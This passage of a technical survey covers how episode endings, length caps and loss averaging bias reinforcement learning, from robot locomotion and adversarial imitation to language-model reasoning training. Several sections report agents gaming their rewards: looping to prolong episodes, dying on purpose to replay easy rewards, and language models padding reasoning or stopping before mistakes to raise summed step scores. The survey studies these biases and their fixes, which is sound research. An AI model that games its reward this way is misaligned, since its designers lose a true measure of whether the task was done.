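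HalfCheetah, whose episodes continue after a fall, coped much better with unfamiliar starting positions. An agent trained from a narrow range of starting positions scored 2,118 when its joints could start anywhere in their full range, while one trained on the full range scored 2,002. Practice on the ground may have helped, but the researchers point to HalfCheetah's natural stability after a fall.

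A designer can give a robot time to recover before ending the episode. *KungfuAthleteBot* (2026) normally ends an episode as soon as tracking becomes bad. During recovery, it ends the episode only after tracking has been bad for 150 consecutive steps (three seconds). A single good step resets the count.

Recovery can also be trained as a separate task. Peng and colleagues trained one policy for getting up from the front and another for getting up from the back, then combined them with policies for flips, kicks and rolls. The combined system favoured the policy whose critic predicted the highest return in the current state. After a fall, this was the appropriate policy for getting up, so the designers didn't have to specify when to switch.

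### Good solutions that the rule forbids

A termination rule also excludes any good behaviour that passes through a forbidden state. Many humanoid projects end an episode when the robot's body is too low or too tilted, so the robot can't learn to crawl or lie down. *Embrace Collisions* (2025) instead ends the episode if the body is more than 0.5 from its target position or its angles are too far from their targets, which allows the robot to lie down when the target is lying down. The rule applies only when the robot should have reached a target pose, so the robot can choose how to move between poses.

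In MOReL, the forbidden states are those missing from the data. Kidambi and colleagues bound the resulting loss. With plenty of data and a good planner, it is at most

2r_max/(1 − γ) × γᵀ

if the best policy first enters unknown territory after T steps and no reward is larger than r_max. With r_max = 1 and γ = 0.99, this is about 73 if T is 100, but only 1.3 if T is 500. The remedy is better data. For the simulated Hopper, records of a partly trained policy led to a score of 3,642, while records of random behaviour led to 2,354.

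Chane-Sane and colleagues measured how much an unsuitable rule reduced the real Solo-12's success rate. Some of the robot's limits concerned style, such as keeping its body level, and normally applied only on flat ground. When the researchers enforced these limits everywhere, average success on the obstacles fell from 79% to 34%. On the platform it fell from 77.5% to 17.5%, because the robot has to tilt its body and lift its shoulders to climb up.

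## Learned rewards and the information an ending gives away

A designer who writes a reward function by hand can check whether a typical step earns a positive or negative reward, and add an alive bonus or a step penalty if needed. When a program learns the reward from demonstrations, people's preferences or the novelty of what the agent sees, nobody chooses the reward's zero point. The reinforcement learning algorithm still assigns termination a value of zero, so the agent may seek or avoid endings merely because of how the reward was learned.

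### A classifier as the reward

*Imitation learning* trains an agent to copy an expert. *Adversarial* imitation learning, which Ho and Ermon introduced in 2016 with an algorithm called GAIL, trains two networks against each other. One is a classifier that takes a single step (a state and an action) and estimates the probability D that it came from the expert's recordings rather than from the agent. The other is the agent's policy, which earns more reward the more its steps resemble the expert's. If the agent matches the expert perfectly, the classifier can do no better than chance, and D is 0.5 everywhere.

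Researchers turn D into a reward in several ways:

| D | −log(1 − D) | log D | log D − log(1 − D) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.11 | −2.30 | −2.20 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | −0.69 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 2.30 | −0.11 | 2.20 |

All three increase with D. Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021) note in *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?* that if all episodes have the same length, maximising any of the three brings the agent's behaviour closer to the expert's, though each corresponds to a different measure of distance. If the agent can affect the length, the sign of the reward also matters.

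The original GAIL reward, −log(1 − D), is never negative, so even a step that looks nothing like the expert's is at least as good as ending the episode. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (Jena, Agrawal and Sycara, 2020) calls the resulting incentive to prolong episodes *survival bias*. The reward log D is never positive, and the paper calls the resulting incentive to end episodes early *termination bias*.

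The difference between the two logarithms can be positive or negative, but Kostrikov and colleagues point out that it is mostly negative at first, because a classifier can easily tell an untrained agent from an expert. If D is 0.1 on every step and γ is 0.99, continuing forever gives a discounted return of about −220. The agent may therefore learn to end its episodes before it learns anything from the expert.

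### Why looping pays

Kostrikov and colleagues illustrate survival bias with a task that has three states. The expert goes from state 1 to state 2 and then to the goal, which ends the episode. The agent can also step back from state 2 to state 1. Let a be the reward for the step from state 1 to state 2, and b the reward for the final step. A fully trained classifier gives the step back a reward of about 0, because the expert never takes it. The expert's route then returns a + γb, while going back once before finishing returns

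a + 0 + γ²a + γ³b

The expert's route is better only if

a < (1 − γ²)/γ × b

At γ = 0.99, this means that a must be less than about 0.02 of b.

The actual ratio depends on how often the expert and the agent take each step. Half of the expert's steps go from state 1 to state 2, and half go to the goal. An agent that loops once takes four steps, of which two go from state 1 to state 2, one goes back and one goes to the goal. The best estimate of D for a step is the expert's share divided by the sum of both shares:

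- from state 1 to state 2, 0.5/(0.5 + 0.5) = 1/2
- from state 2 to the goal, 0.5/(0.5 + 0.25) = 2/3

The rewards are therefore −log(1/2) = 0.69 and −log(1/3) = 1.10. The first is about 0.63 times the second, and this ratio is more than 30 times the limit. The expert's route has a return of 1.78, compared with 2.44 for looping once and about 35 for looping forever.

Training the classifier further would not solve this. Exactly half of the agent's steps go from state 1 to state 2, however many times it loops. The expert's share is the same, so D for that step stays at 0.5. The classifier can't penalize the step back either, because the reward can't fall below zero.

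Jena and colleagues calculate when looping becomes worthwhile with a perfect classifier, which gives a reward of R for each of the expert's actions and 0 for any other. One step from the end of the expert's route, the agent can finish and collect R, or alternate between wrong and right actions forever. Alternating is worth

γR/(1 − γ²)

This value is at least R when γ is about 0.618 or higher, and almost 50R when γ = 0.99. The result resembles hovering beside a goal, but here no designer added a reward for being close.

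### High scores without demonstrations

To test how well an agent could do from survival bias alone, Kostrikov and colleagues replaced the classifier with a constant output of 0.5. The agent then earned 0.69 on every step, whatever it did, and received no information from the expert. On Hopper, the simulated one-legged robot, it still scored about 1,000, roughly a third of the expert's score. It also outperformed behavioural cloning, which trains a network to predict the expert's action in each state. A respectable score on Hopper is therefore weak evidence that an agent has imitated the expert.

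Jena and colleagues ran the same kind of control on small grids where the agent should finish quickly. With a constant positive reward, the agent never succeeded. With a constant negative reward, it reached the goal every time on an empty grid, where reaching the goal was the only way to stop the penalties, and 25% of the time on a grid where it first had to fetch a key and unlock a door.

### Learning the value of an ending

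Kostrikov and colleagues proposed fixing this by learning a reward for the absorbing state too. Whenever an expert or agent episode terminates, the program adds a step into the absorbing state and another from that state to itself. An extra input marks the state as absorbing, and all its other inputs are zero. The classifier scores these steps like any others. If the expert's episodes end and the agent's do not, D is high in the absorbing state, so the agent gains by ending its episode. If the agent keeps falling and the expert never does, D is low there, so the agent gains more by staying upright.

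In the three-state example, suppose D is 0.5 in the absorbing state and the other scores stay the same. The agent now earns 0.69 per step forever after reaching the goal. The expert's route returns 69.7, looping once returns 69.0 and looping forever still returns 35, so finishing immediately is best.

The researchers tested the method on a simulated robot arm with three blocks on a table. One task was to reach a particular block as quickly as possible, and the other was to push one block next to another. People wearing virtual-reality headsets recorded 600 demonstrations. With the reward −log(1 − D) and no learned absorbing-state reward, the agent failed completely. With the correction, it learned quickly, even though the human demonstrations were noisy and sometimes inefficient.

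### Neutral rewards and several kinds of ending

Jena and colleagues object that this method uses the same absorbing state for every ending, so success and failure look alike after the episode ends. In the three-state example, rewards in the absorbing state make up about 68 of the 69.7 return. If another ending led to the same absorbing state, the agent would collect most of that return there too.

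They propose leaving out the absorbing state and using a *neutral* reward, one that can be positive or negative, such as log D − log(1 − D). Suppose again that the classifier is perfect, but now gives R for the expert's actions and −R for others. One step from the end, alternating between wrong and right actions is worth

−R + γR − γ²R + … = −R/(1 + γ)

Finishing correctly earns the agent R, so it no longer gains by looping. Ending the episode with a wrong action earns −R, so it has no incentive to end the episode that way either.

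Their experiments used five grids. The empty grid and the one with the key have a single ending, at the goal. In the others, the episode can also end in failure. GoToDoor has four doors, and opening any of them ends the episode, but only the red one counts. In RedBlueDoors, the agent must open the red door before the blue one, and opening the blue door always ends the episode. DistShift has lava beside the route to the goal. Each agent learned from 1,000 expert episodes, and these were its success rates:

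| Reward | Empty | DoorKey | GoToDoor | RedBlueDoors | DistShift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −log(1 − D) | 3% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| log D | 100% | 100% | 93% | 83% | 85% |
| Learned absorbing-state reward | 100% | 83% | 26% | 70% | 76% |
| Neutral reward | 100% | 100% | 97% | 91% | 97% |

Agents with the positive reward nearly always continued until the time limit. In GoToDoor, the agent with a learned absorbing-state reward succeeded about as often as one that opened doors at random, as the objection predicts. The test was fairly small, with three training runs per method, and the researchers wrote their own version of the absorbing-state method using a different learning algorithm from the original. The argument for neutral rewards also assumes a perfect classifier, so it doesn't apply to the start of training, when most rewards are negative.

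### Larger comparisons

The largest test of these choices supports learning an absorbing-state reward. Orsini and colleagues trained more than 500,000 agents on ten tasks, varying more than 50 design choices. In five of the tasks, the episode ended early if a robot fell over or a robotic hand dropped a pen. On these five, −log(1 − D) did much better than the other rewards when there was no absorbing state, but adding one removed the advantage. The researchers concluded that much of the earlier success came from the bias in the reward rather than from imitation.

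Wang and Li (2021), in *Reward function shape exploration in adversarial imitation learning*, reach a different conclusion. They compared eight rewards on six simulated robots, without an absorbing-state reward. These are the scores for three of them, where 1 is about the expert's level:

| Robot | −log(1 − D) | log D | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 1.10 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Hopper | 1.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
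| Walker2d | 1.07 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| BipedalWalker | 0.97 | 0.02 | 0.32 |
| HalfCheetah | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.11 |
| Reacher | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.91 |

Because the positive reward worked in every task, Wang and Li suggest that survival bias may be less widespread than researchers had thought. But their results seem to fit the theory better than that conclusion implies. The first four robots' episodes end when they fall, so a bias towards survival helps them. HalfCheetah and Reacher have episodes of fixed length, and the sign of the reward made almost no difference there. The study deliberately used standard control tasks rather than grids like Jena's, where an agent should finish as soon as possible.

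It does show that a positive reward is not enough by itself. One of the other rewards ranged from 1 to about 2.7, so surviving longer always increased the total, but the agent scored only 0.56 on Hopper and about 0 on Ant. Wang and Li suspect that giving at least 1 for every step, however unlike the expert's, harms early learning. *SQIL* (2019) similarly reports that, in a task where crashes ended the episode, GAIL with a bias towards avoiding crashes did no better than a corrected version, possibly because the classifier had to learn from images.

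### Methods without a classifier

The problem also affects imitation methods that never train a classifier. IQ-Learn learns the value of each action directly from demonstrations, with the reward left implicit. *LS-IQ* (2023) found that IQ-Learn wrongly treats the value after termination as zero. Suppose the implicit reward is 1 on the expert's steps and −1 on the agent's. At γ = 0.99, an agent's step into an absorbing state should have a value of −100, because the −1 repeats forever, but IQ-Learn moves the value towards −1. This makes the penalty for a bad ending far too small, and in a test the agent could not reach the goal consistently. LS-IQ also learns the value of the absorbing state. *RAPID* (2025), which trains drones to fly fast using camera images, builds on LS-IQ and handles absorbing states the same way.

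*Arrive and Survive* (2026) finds a similar error in agents that learn to reach goals without any reward function. These agents learn from their own recordings which states tend to follow which actions. If the agent is going to fail in 10 steps, its remaining future carries only

1 − γ¹⁰ ≈ 0.10

of the discounted weight of an endless future at γ = 0.99. The standard method compares the futures it has observed with one another but ignores the missing 90%, much as if AIXI's missing probability had simply vanished. It therefore overestimates the chance of reaching a goal by a dangerous route.

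The paper's correction weights the critic's training by the share that remains and adds the logarithm of that share to the policy's objective. In this example, the logarithm is about −2.3, so it acts as a penalty for risk. The only extra information the correction needs is whether an episode ended in failure. In navigation and walking tasks, the correction improved both survival and success at reaching goals. It counts an episode as survived if it reaches the time limit without a failure, even though the agent might have failed soon afterwards.

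### A pair of tests for bias

*DERAIL* (Freire, Gleave and colleagues, 2020), a set of small diagnostic tasks, includes two that can quickly detect these biases. Both have the same three states. The agent can move back and forth between the first two for 10 steps, or enter the third and end the episode early. In EarlyTerm+ every reward is 1, so the agent should keep moving. In EarlyTerm− every reward is −1, so it should end the episode as soon as it can. An algorithm with survival bias passes the first test and fails the second, while one with termination bias does the opposite.

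The researchers tested three published implementations of GAIL. Two matched the expert on EarlyTerm+ but did worse than random behaviour on EarlyTerm−. The third had the reverse pattern. A comparison between GAIL and another algorithm could therefore depend on which implementation of GAIL is used.

### What the ending reveals

Even after the bias is corrected, the termination rule still contains information about the task, which makes it harder to measure how well an algorithm learns from people. For example, whoever wrote a rule that ends the episode when a walking robot falls knew that the robot should stay upright, and the algorithm benefits from that knowledge.

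The documentation of imitation, an open-source library of imitation and reward-learning algorithms, therefore recommends testing only on fixed-length episodes. It says an algorithm can solve Cart-Pole and MountainCar by learning a single bit, the sign of the reward. In Cart-Pole, any constant positive reward favours keeping the pole up. In MountainCar, where the episode ends when a car reaches the top of a hill, any constant negative reward favours climbing it. Learning an absorbing-state reward doesn't remove the information given away by the ending, but only lets different algorithms exploit it equally.

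By default, the *imitation* library stops with an error if a user tries to train GAIL, AIRL (the method that introduced the difference reward) or a preference-based method on episodes of varying length. The check doesn't apply to behavioural cloning, which learns from individual steps and can't exploit the length of an episode. Users can turn the check off, for instance to study the bias or because the ending is simple but the task is hard, as when a robot solves a Rubik's cube in episodes that end if the robot falls over. For hard tasks like this, the developers ask researchers to disclose the extra information the ending provides. *imitation* (2022) also warns that episodes of varying length have confounded earlier evaluations.

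How much an ending reveals depends on the rule that triggers it. For emergency stops, Pronovost and colleagues propose measuring this by the largest difference in true reward between any two policies that keep stops to a minimum. If a supervisor stops every departure from the best policy, only that policy remains, so the difference is zero and the stops define the whole task. If the supervisor forbids only one action in one state, many policies remain, including some that are useless.

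### Learning from preferences

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) removed this source of information in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. A person watched pairs of clips lasting one or two seconds and chose the better one. A network learned a reward that predicted these choices, and the agent trained on that reward. With predicted totals of R₁ and R₂ for the two clips, the probability that the person prefers the first is

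e^R₁/(e^R₁ + e^R₂)

If both clips have k steps, adding c to every reward multiplies each of the three terms by e^(kc). The factors cancel, so the prediction stays the same. Comparisons between clips of equal length therefore can't determine whether the network should give ordinary steps positive or negative rewards. The researchers chose a level themselves by shifting the learned rewards to an average of zero.

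In a task with endings, that choice would create a new bias. An average step would earn 0, the same as being dead, so an agent doing worse than average could gain by ending the episode. The average also changes during training, so a step that earned 0.5 early on might later earn −0.5 because the agent had improved.

The researchers avoided this by removing episodes of varying length. In their simulated robot tasks, they replaced each termination rule with a penalty for leaving the permitted range, which the agent had to learn about from the comparisons. In Atari games, they still reset the game when it was over but didn't tell the agent, so it experienced one continuous episode. Human raters supplied the information about failure instead. Their instructions were to treat a clip in which the player dies as definitely bad, and a clip that began after the death as average play. On the robot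 tasks, 700 comparisons were enough to nearly match ordinary training with the true reward, so the agents could learn without hints from termination.

Freire and colleagues tested an implementation without such precautions on EarlyTerm+ and EarlyTerm−. In both, every clip of a given length has the same total reward, so the comparisons contain no information. The implementation kept whatever reward its network started with, so some training runs matched the expert by luck, while others did no better than random.

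### Curiosity after death

Curiosity rewards can favor survival when the end of an episode cuts off future reward. A common version rewards the agent for the squared error in its prediction of what it will see next, which is never negative, so staying alive can only add reward. To remove this bias, *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* dropped the termination signal and bootstrapped past every death. One version of the curious agent, trained without the game score or the termination signal, still earned more points than random play in 75% of the Atari games tested. The paper notes that earlier experiments with curiosity alone had neglected this issue, so some of their success may have come from the termination signal.

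In *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (2018), Burda, Edwards and colleagues measured the effect on exploration, mainly in Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game with many rooms and few rewards. They argue that an agent will be too cautious if its curiosity reward ends with the game. Dying only means playing through familiar rooms again, but the agent treats it as the loss of all future discoveries.

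Suppose an agent expects discoveries worth 20 if it plays safely and 18 if it has to restart. A difficult jump leads to a secret room worth an extra 5, but the jump fails 60% of the time, and failing ends the game. If termination sets future curiosity rewards to zero, jumping is worth 0.4 × 25 = 10, so the agent plays safely. If curiosity rewards continue after the restart, jumping is worth 10 + 0.6 × 18 = 20.8, so the agent jumps.

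In experiments with no game score, agents explored more rooms when their curiosity rewards continued across games, and one run found 21. But Burda and colleagues didn't want the game's own rewards to continue after death, because an agent could then collect an easy reward near the start, die on purpose and repeat this forever, like the Road Runner agents that died to replay part of a level.

"Exploration by Random Network Distillation" gives the critic two separate outputs, one for the game score and one for the curiosity reward, and adds them together. At a game over, the learning target sets the future score to zero but still includes future curiosity rewards. Agents trained this way found more rooms than agents whose learning targets cut off both at game over, although their average scores were similar.

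## Length limits on language-model answers

A language model writes an answer one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) treats each answer as an episode. The state is the question plus everything the model has written so far, and each action adds one token. The episode stops when the model produces an end-of-sequence token or the answer reaches a length cap. Producing the end-of-sequence token is a termination, and the model's output determines when it happens. Reaching the cap is usually a truncation, because the model could have kept writing and developers often allow longer answers after training than during it.

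When developers train models on maths problems, a program usually checks the result and gives a single reward at the end. Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues (2025), in *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning*, note that developers commonly set γ to 1. A lower value would penalize long answers heavily. At γ = 0.999, a correct answer of 5,000 tokens would keep less than 1% of its reward.

Bootstrapping at the cap would require an estimate of how likely an unfinished answer is to turn out correct. Many developers use GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which has no critic to supply one. It samples several answers to the same question and gives each an advantage of

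(reward − group average) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training makes every token in an answer more likely if this number is positive and less likely if it is negative. The developer has to decide what reward to give an answer that the length limit cuts off before it reaches a result.

### What each treatment rewards

Suppose a model gives eight answers to a question: three right, three wrong and two cut off. A right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, except in the last row, which uses the rewards from a system called DAPO, described below. These are the advantages under four treatments:

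| Treatment of cut answers | Right | Wrong | Cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score them as wrong | 1.29 | −0.77 | −0.77 |
| Score them −1, below wrong | 1.12 | −0.16 | −1.44 |
| Leave them out of the loss | 1.29 | −0.77 | 0 |
| Penalize length near the cap | 1.22 | −0.41 | −1.22 |

Under the first treatment, a model about to reach the cap loses nothing by guessing. Under the second, even a hopeless guess is better than no answer. The third can make guessing a mistake, because a wrong answer has an advantage of −0.77 and a cut-off answer has an advantage of 0. A guess is worthwhile only if its chance of being right is above 3/8, the group's average reward. On a hard question, the model can therefore avoid a penalty by writing until it reaches the cap.

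### Too little room to finish

*What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a training run on Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. A 256-token cap cut off every answer, so all of them failed the check. Every advantage was therefore zero, and the model learned nothing. The developers eventually raised the cap to 1,024 tokens, which cut off about 3% of answers, and the reward rose to 2.96 out of roughly 3.

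*Batched Contextual Reinforcement II* (2026) calls this problem "reward starvation". It puts several problems in one prompt, under a shared cap, and averages the score over all of them. Two answers that are cut off by the cap can then still get different rewards, for example if one has solved three problems out of four and the other only one. This allowed much shorter caps and reduced the tokens used per training step by about 80%.

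A length cap that cuts off only some answers pushes a model to be brief. In the *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025), a cap of about 8,000 tokens initially cut off around 40% of answers, which scored 0. Accuracy across all answers rose during training, but accuracy among finished answers fell sharply over the first 100 steps before beginning to recover.

Overall accuracy can rise while accuracy among finished answers falls. If 60% of answers finish and 70% of those are right, overall accuracy is 42%. If 90% finish and 60% of those are right, it is 54%. The fall doesn't necessarily mean that the model's reasoning got worse, since the finished answers may now include answers to harder problems that the model previously had no room to complete.

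Some developers deliberately use length limits to make a model's answers shorter. *Learn to Reason Efficiently with Adaptive Length-based Reward Shaping* (2025) trained a small model with a cap of 8,192 tokens instead of its usual 32,768, scored answers that were cut off as wrong, and reports a 71% improvement in token efficiency. But the cap affected hard problems far more than easy ones. Over 75% of the model's answers to problems from AIME, a difficult American maths competition, were longer than 8,192 tokens, compared with 15% of its answers to an easier set called MATH500.

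A cap can also shorten answers when the developer only wants to save computing time. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PAEC*, capped answers at 3,072 tokens because they had limited computing power. The cap cut off about a tenth of answers at first, but that share soon fell and stayed low. They acknowledge that the cap may have selected against long answers.

Rewarding short correct answers may teach a model to guess. *Double-Rollout Reinforcement Learning with Sampling-based Reward Estimation* (2026) took correct answers from two models, removed the last 10% of the reasoning and had a model complete it again. The new ending was correct less often when the original answer was shorter, which suggests that many of the short answers had relied on a guess.

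### Scoring cut answers below wrong ones

In *Towards Flash Thinking via Decoupled Advantage Policy Optimization*, Tan, Gao and colleagues (2025) gave right answers a reward of 1, wrong answers 0 and overlong answers −1, because about 10% of their model's answers were abnormally long and repetitive.

Scoring cut-off answers below wrong ones can reinforce wrong answers. If a group has four wrong answers and four cut-off ones, its average reward is −0.5 and each wrong answer gets an advantage of +1. The model then learns to repeat its mistakes because they were shorter than the alternatives. Tan and colleagues fixed this by capping the advantage of a wrong answer at zero. They also kept the advantage of every right answer positive, since a separate length penalty could otherwise push it below zero.

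### Leaving cut answers out of the loss

*DAPO* (2025), an open-source training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, originally penalized answers that were cut off at the length limit. Its developers worried that this penalty could teach the model that sound reasoning was wrong merely because it was long. When they excluded the cut-off answers from the loss, training became much more stable, and the model's score on the 2024 AIME rose from 30% to 36%.

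The benefit of leaving cut answers out seems to depend on the cap. *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025) compared leaving them out with penalizing them as it raised the cap during training. Leaving them out helped less at 16K tokens than at 8K and made almost no difference at 24K. At 32K, penalizing them worked better. The survey *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that Skywork's developers also decided against leaving cut answers out, because it brought no improvement later in training, when the cap was around 32K.

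One likely reason is that a short cap cuts off a lot of good reasoning, while a long one mostly cuts off answers that were making no progress. *Part I* (2025), a comparison of common training techniques, found that at high caps the rule mainly removed unproductive answers. With a cap of 20K, it also made answers longer. A model that keeps repeating itself needs to learn to stop, and it can't learn this from answers that the rule removes.

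Leaving out cut-off answers also shifts training towards questions the model can already solve, because, as *DUET* (2026) points out, unfinished answers come mostly from questions it finds difficult. *DUET* stops most answers that have run unusually long without giving a result, but lets a random few continue to their natural end and gives these more weight. If one in ten continued, for instance, each would count ten times. Finishing these answers takes extra compute, but it replaces a guess about the missing reward with the actual reward.

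A smaller choice is whether a cut answer still counts towards the group average. *ScienceIDE* (2026), which trains agents on scientific code, counts it. In a group with three right answers and five cut ones, each right answer then has an advantage of 1.29. If the cut answers were also removed from the average, the remaining rewards would all be equal and the model would learn nothing from the group.

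### A penalty that grows near the cap

DAPO's developers also introduced a gradual penalty. For an answer of L tokens, they add to the reward

- 0, if L ≤ L_max − L_cache
- (L_max − L_cache − L)/L_cache, if L_max − L_cache < L ≤ L_max
- −1, if L > L_max

The maximum length, L_max, is 20,480 tokens, and the penalty zone, L_cache, covers the last 4,096, so the penalty starts at 16,384. An answer of 18,432 tokens is halfway through the zone and has 0.5 subtracted from its reward. Before the penalty, a right answer gets 1 and a wrong one gets −1, so even a right answer at the end of the zone gets 0, more than any wrong answer. An answer that reaches the cap without a result gets −2.

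The developers added their changes one at a time and measured the model's average score on the 2024 AIME over 32 attempts:

| Version | Score |
|---|---|
| GRPO | 30 |
| + Cut answers left out of the loss | 36 |
| + More room to raise the probability of unlikely tokens | 38 |
| + Gradual length penalty | 41 |
| + Equal weight for every token | 42 |
| + No questions with all answers right or all wrong | 50 |

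Each score includes the changes above it, so a different order might have given different gains. The competition has only 30 problems, so the 3-point gain from the length penalty is about one problem.

He, Luo and colleagues (*VL Norm*, 2025) later tested both length treatments on Countdown with a 3-billion-parameter model. They trained it with DAPO's other changes and either left cut-off answers out of training, used the gradual penalty or did neither. Neither treatment helped. Leaving out cut-off answers produced the longest answers, probably because the model was no longer penalized for exceeding the limit. The gradual penalty produced the shortest, which He and colleagues think limited exploration and performance.

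Different penalty settings may explain some of the disagreement between He et al. and DAPO. He et al. used a penalty zone of 2,048 tokens. With their usual cap of 3,072 tokens, the penalty presumably began after 1,024 tokens, a third of the way to the cap. In DAPO it began four-fifths of the way. Neither experiment covers enough tasks to show which treatment is generally better.

### Cutting only the unusually long answers

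In *Anti-Length Shift*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked at questions that a model already answered correctly every time. All the answers to such a question earn the same reward, so GRPO does not directly train the model to change them, yet they grew longer during training. Words such as "wait" and "however", which often begin a new round of checking, became more common on both easy and hard questions. Wu and colleagues conclude that a habit the model learns on hard questions carries over to easy ones.

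The remedy applies only when every answer in a group is correct. It calculates the mean and standard deviation of the answers' lengths and truncates any answer more than three standard deviations longer than the mean, if doing so removes at least 32 tokens. It then scores the truncated answer again.

For example, suppose 31 correct answers have 1,000 tokens each and another has 3,000. The threshold is about 2,106 tokens. If the long answer gives its result only at the end, the cut removes the result and the score falls from 1 to 0. The advantages, which were all zero before the cut, become about −5.6 for the long answer and 0.18 for each of the others. The rule needs large groups because no answer in a group of eight can be three standard deviations above the mean. Wu and colleagues used 32 answers per question.

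The rule cut only about 0.5% of answers, but the trained models wrote far less. These are their accuracy and average number of tokens on the 2024 AIME:

| Model size (parameters) | Before | Trained with 8K cap | Trained with 4K cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 30.0%, 15,498 | 52.2%, 5,151 | 43.1%, 3,342 |
| 7 billion | 55.1%, 13,088 | 62.6%, 4,903 | 54.8%, 2,958 |
| 32 billion | 72.4%, 10,299 | 73.2%, 4,151 | 65.3%, 2,622 |

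The new rule can't account for the whole effect, because every run also had an ordinary length cap below the models' average answer length before training. The cap probably caused much of the effect on hard problems, where the rule seldom applies. With the tighter cap, the largest model lost 7 points of accuracy.

### Pressure from the loss

A model may learn to write longer or shorter answers even without a cap, because the *loss*, the quantity that the training algorithm minimises, can depend on length even when the return does not. With a single final reward and γ = 1, for example, a correct answer has a return of 1 whether it takes 100 tokens or 10,000.

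GRPO averages the loss over the tokens in each answer. If a wrong answer has an advantage of −1, each token gets a weight of −0.01 in an answer of 100 tokens but −0.001 in an answer of 1,000. Liu and colleagues argue that this pushes the model toward longer answers when it is wrong and shorter ones when it is right. They found the same division by length in five open-source versions of PPO, although PPO's published formula doesn't include it. They suspect that programmers carried it over from pretraining, where every text has the same length, so the division is harmless.

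Their corrected algorithm, Dr. GRPO, divides by a constant instead and doesn't divide the advantage by the group's standard deviation. In a test on a small model, answers grew longer under both algorithms while the reward was rising. When the reward began rising more slowly, GRPO's answers kept getting longer, while the length of Dr. GRPO's levelled off. Dr. GRPO's wrong answers were also much shorter than GRPO's. Some of the growth that researchers had taken as a sign of deeper reasoning may therefore have come from the averaging.

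Fatemi and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about PPO by another route. They show that, apart from errors in the critic's estimates, the average loss for an answer of T tokens is proportional to

−R / (T(1 − λ))

Here R is the final reward minus the critic's estimate just before it, and λ is the PPO constant that controls how far errors pass back to earlier steps. With the usual λ of 0.95, the final reward mostly affects the last few dozen tokens, so averaging over a long answer dilutes it. If R is −0.5, the formula gives 0.01 for 1,000 tokens and 0.001 for 10,000. Negative rewards therefore favour long answers, and positive rewards short ones. Setting λ to 1 removes this effect, but errors in the critic's estimates then add up over the answer and can make training unstable.

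To test this, they trained a small model on four olympiad problems that it never solved, so its reward was always −0.5 and it had no correct answers to learn from. The loss fell as the answers grew longer. A reward of −0.5 on every token would have encouraged the model to stop, but a single −0.5 at the end penalized all lengths equally. The experiment was very small, but it is good evidence that answers can lengthen without becoming more accurate.

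### A dispute about the cause

Fatemi and colleagues reject Liu and colleagues' explanation of GRPO because a longer answer has more tokens to add up as well as a larger number to divide by. In the example above, 100 tokens at −0.01 and 1,000 tokens at −0.001 both total −1. They emphasise the end-of-sequence token instead. When an answer has a negative advantage, training makes all its tokens less likely, including the one that ended it, so the model becomes less likely to stop at that point.

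The two explanations seem compatible. GRPO's averaging also applies to the end-of-sequence token, so training discourages stopping ten times as strongly after a wrong answer of 100 tokens as after one of 1,000. Dr. GRPO removes that difference but still discourages the model from stopping after a wrong answer. Dr. GRPO's results suggest that the averaging matters, but Liu and colleagues changed two things at once, so the results don't isolate its effect.

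Other evidence also suggests that wrong answers drive the growth in length. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) compared two simpler training methods and found that learning from both right and wrong answers produced longer outputs than learning from right answers alone. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) argues that the effect is fairly weak in GRPO because right and wrong answers roughly balance each other. It argues that the effect is stronger in GSPO, a related algorithm that limits updates for whole answers rather than single tokens.

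Dividing by a constant also has a drawback. He and colleagues show that long answers produce noisier updates, and GRPO's averaging reduces this noise. On Countdown, their smaller model reached 81.1% accuracy with GRPO's averaging and 78.1% with a constant. Their own method, which gives long answers less weight but keeps each group's total weight fixed, reached 84.7%. Within a group, tokens in long wrong answers still count for less, so the method wouldn't remove the bias that Liu and colleagues describe.

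The choice of algorithm can reverse the pressure on answer length. When Fatemi and colleagues trained a model with GRPO on four unsolvable problems, its answers shrank to fewer than 80 tokens. All the advantages were zero, which left only a penalty for departing from the original model. They think shorter answers incurred less of this penalty. If so, it acted like a step penalty and favored stopping early.

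Fatemi and colleagues suggest training first on hard problems and then on a few that the model can sometimes solve, so that positive rewards shorten its answers. After a second stage with only eight problems, the average answer from a 1.5-billion-parameter model fell from 6,848 tokens to 3,119. Its average accuracy rose from 57.0% to 58.4%, because a gain on multiple-choice science questions outweighed drops of 1 to 3 points on the three maths tests.

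### Adding up scores for each step

Some developers reward each reasoning step with a score from a *process reward model*, a network that evaluates the answer as it develops. If the return is the sum of these scores, it again depends on the answer's length. As with any per-step reward, positive scores encourage padding and negative scores encourage stopping early.

*Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from training in which both incentives appear. An answer had three thinking steps followed by six solution steps, some of them wrong. The thinking steps scored 0.97, 0.75 and 0.99, for a total of 2.71. The solution steps added up to −0.17, which lowered the total to 2.54. The model would have scored higher by stopping before it tried to solve the problem, and higher still by adding another thinking step.

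Models trained on summed scores learned to think without solving the problems. Training collapsed at step 25, and the average score on five maths tests fell from 39.5 before training to about 30 by step 80. Adding rewards for correct final answers on a tenth of the problems didn't prevent the collapse.

Cheng and colleagues replaced the sum with the lowest score of any step. Extra steps can't raise a minimum, so padding no longer increases the reward. Training stayed stable for much longer, and the average test score reached 49.3. However, a model can still get a higher reward by stopping before it makes a mistake. In the example, the minimum is 0.75 after the thinking steps and −0.70 for the whole answer.

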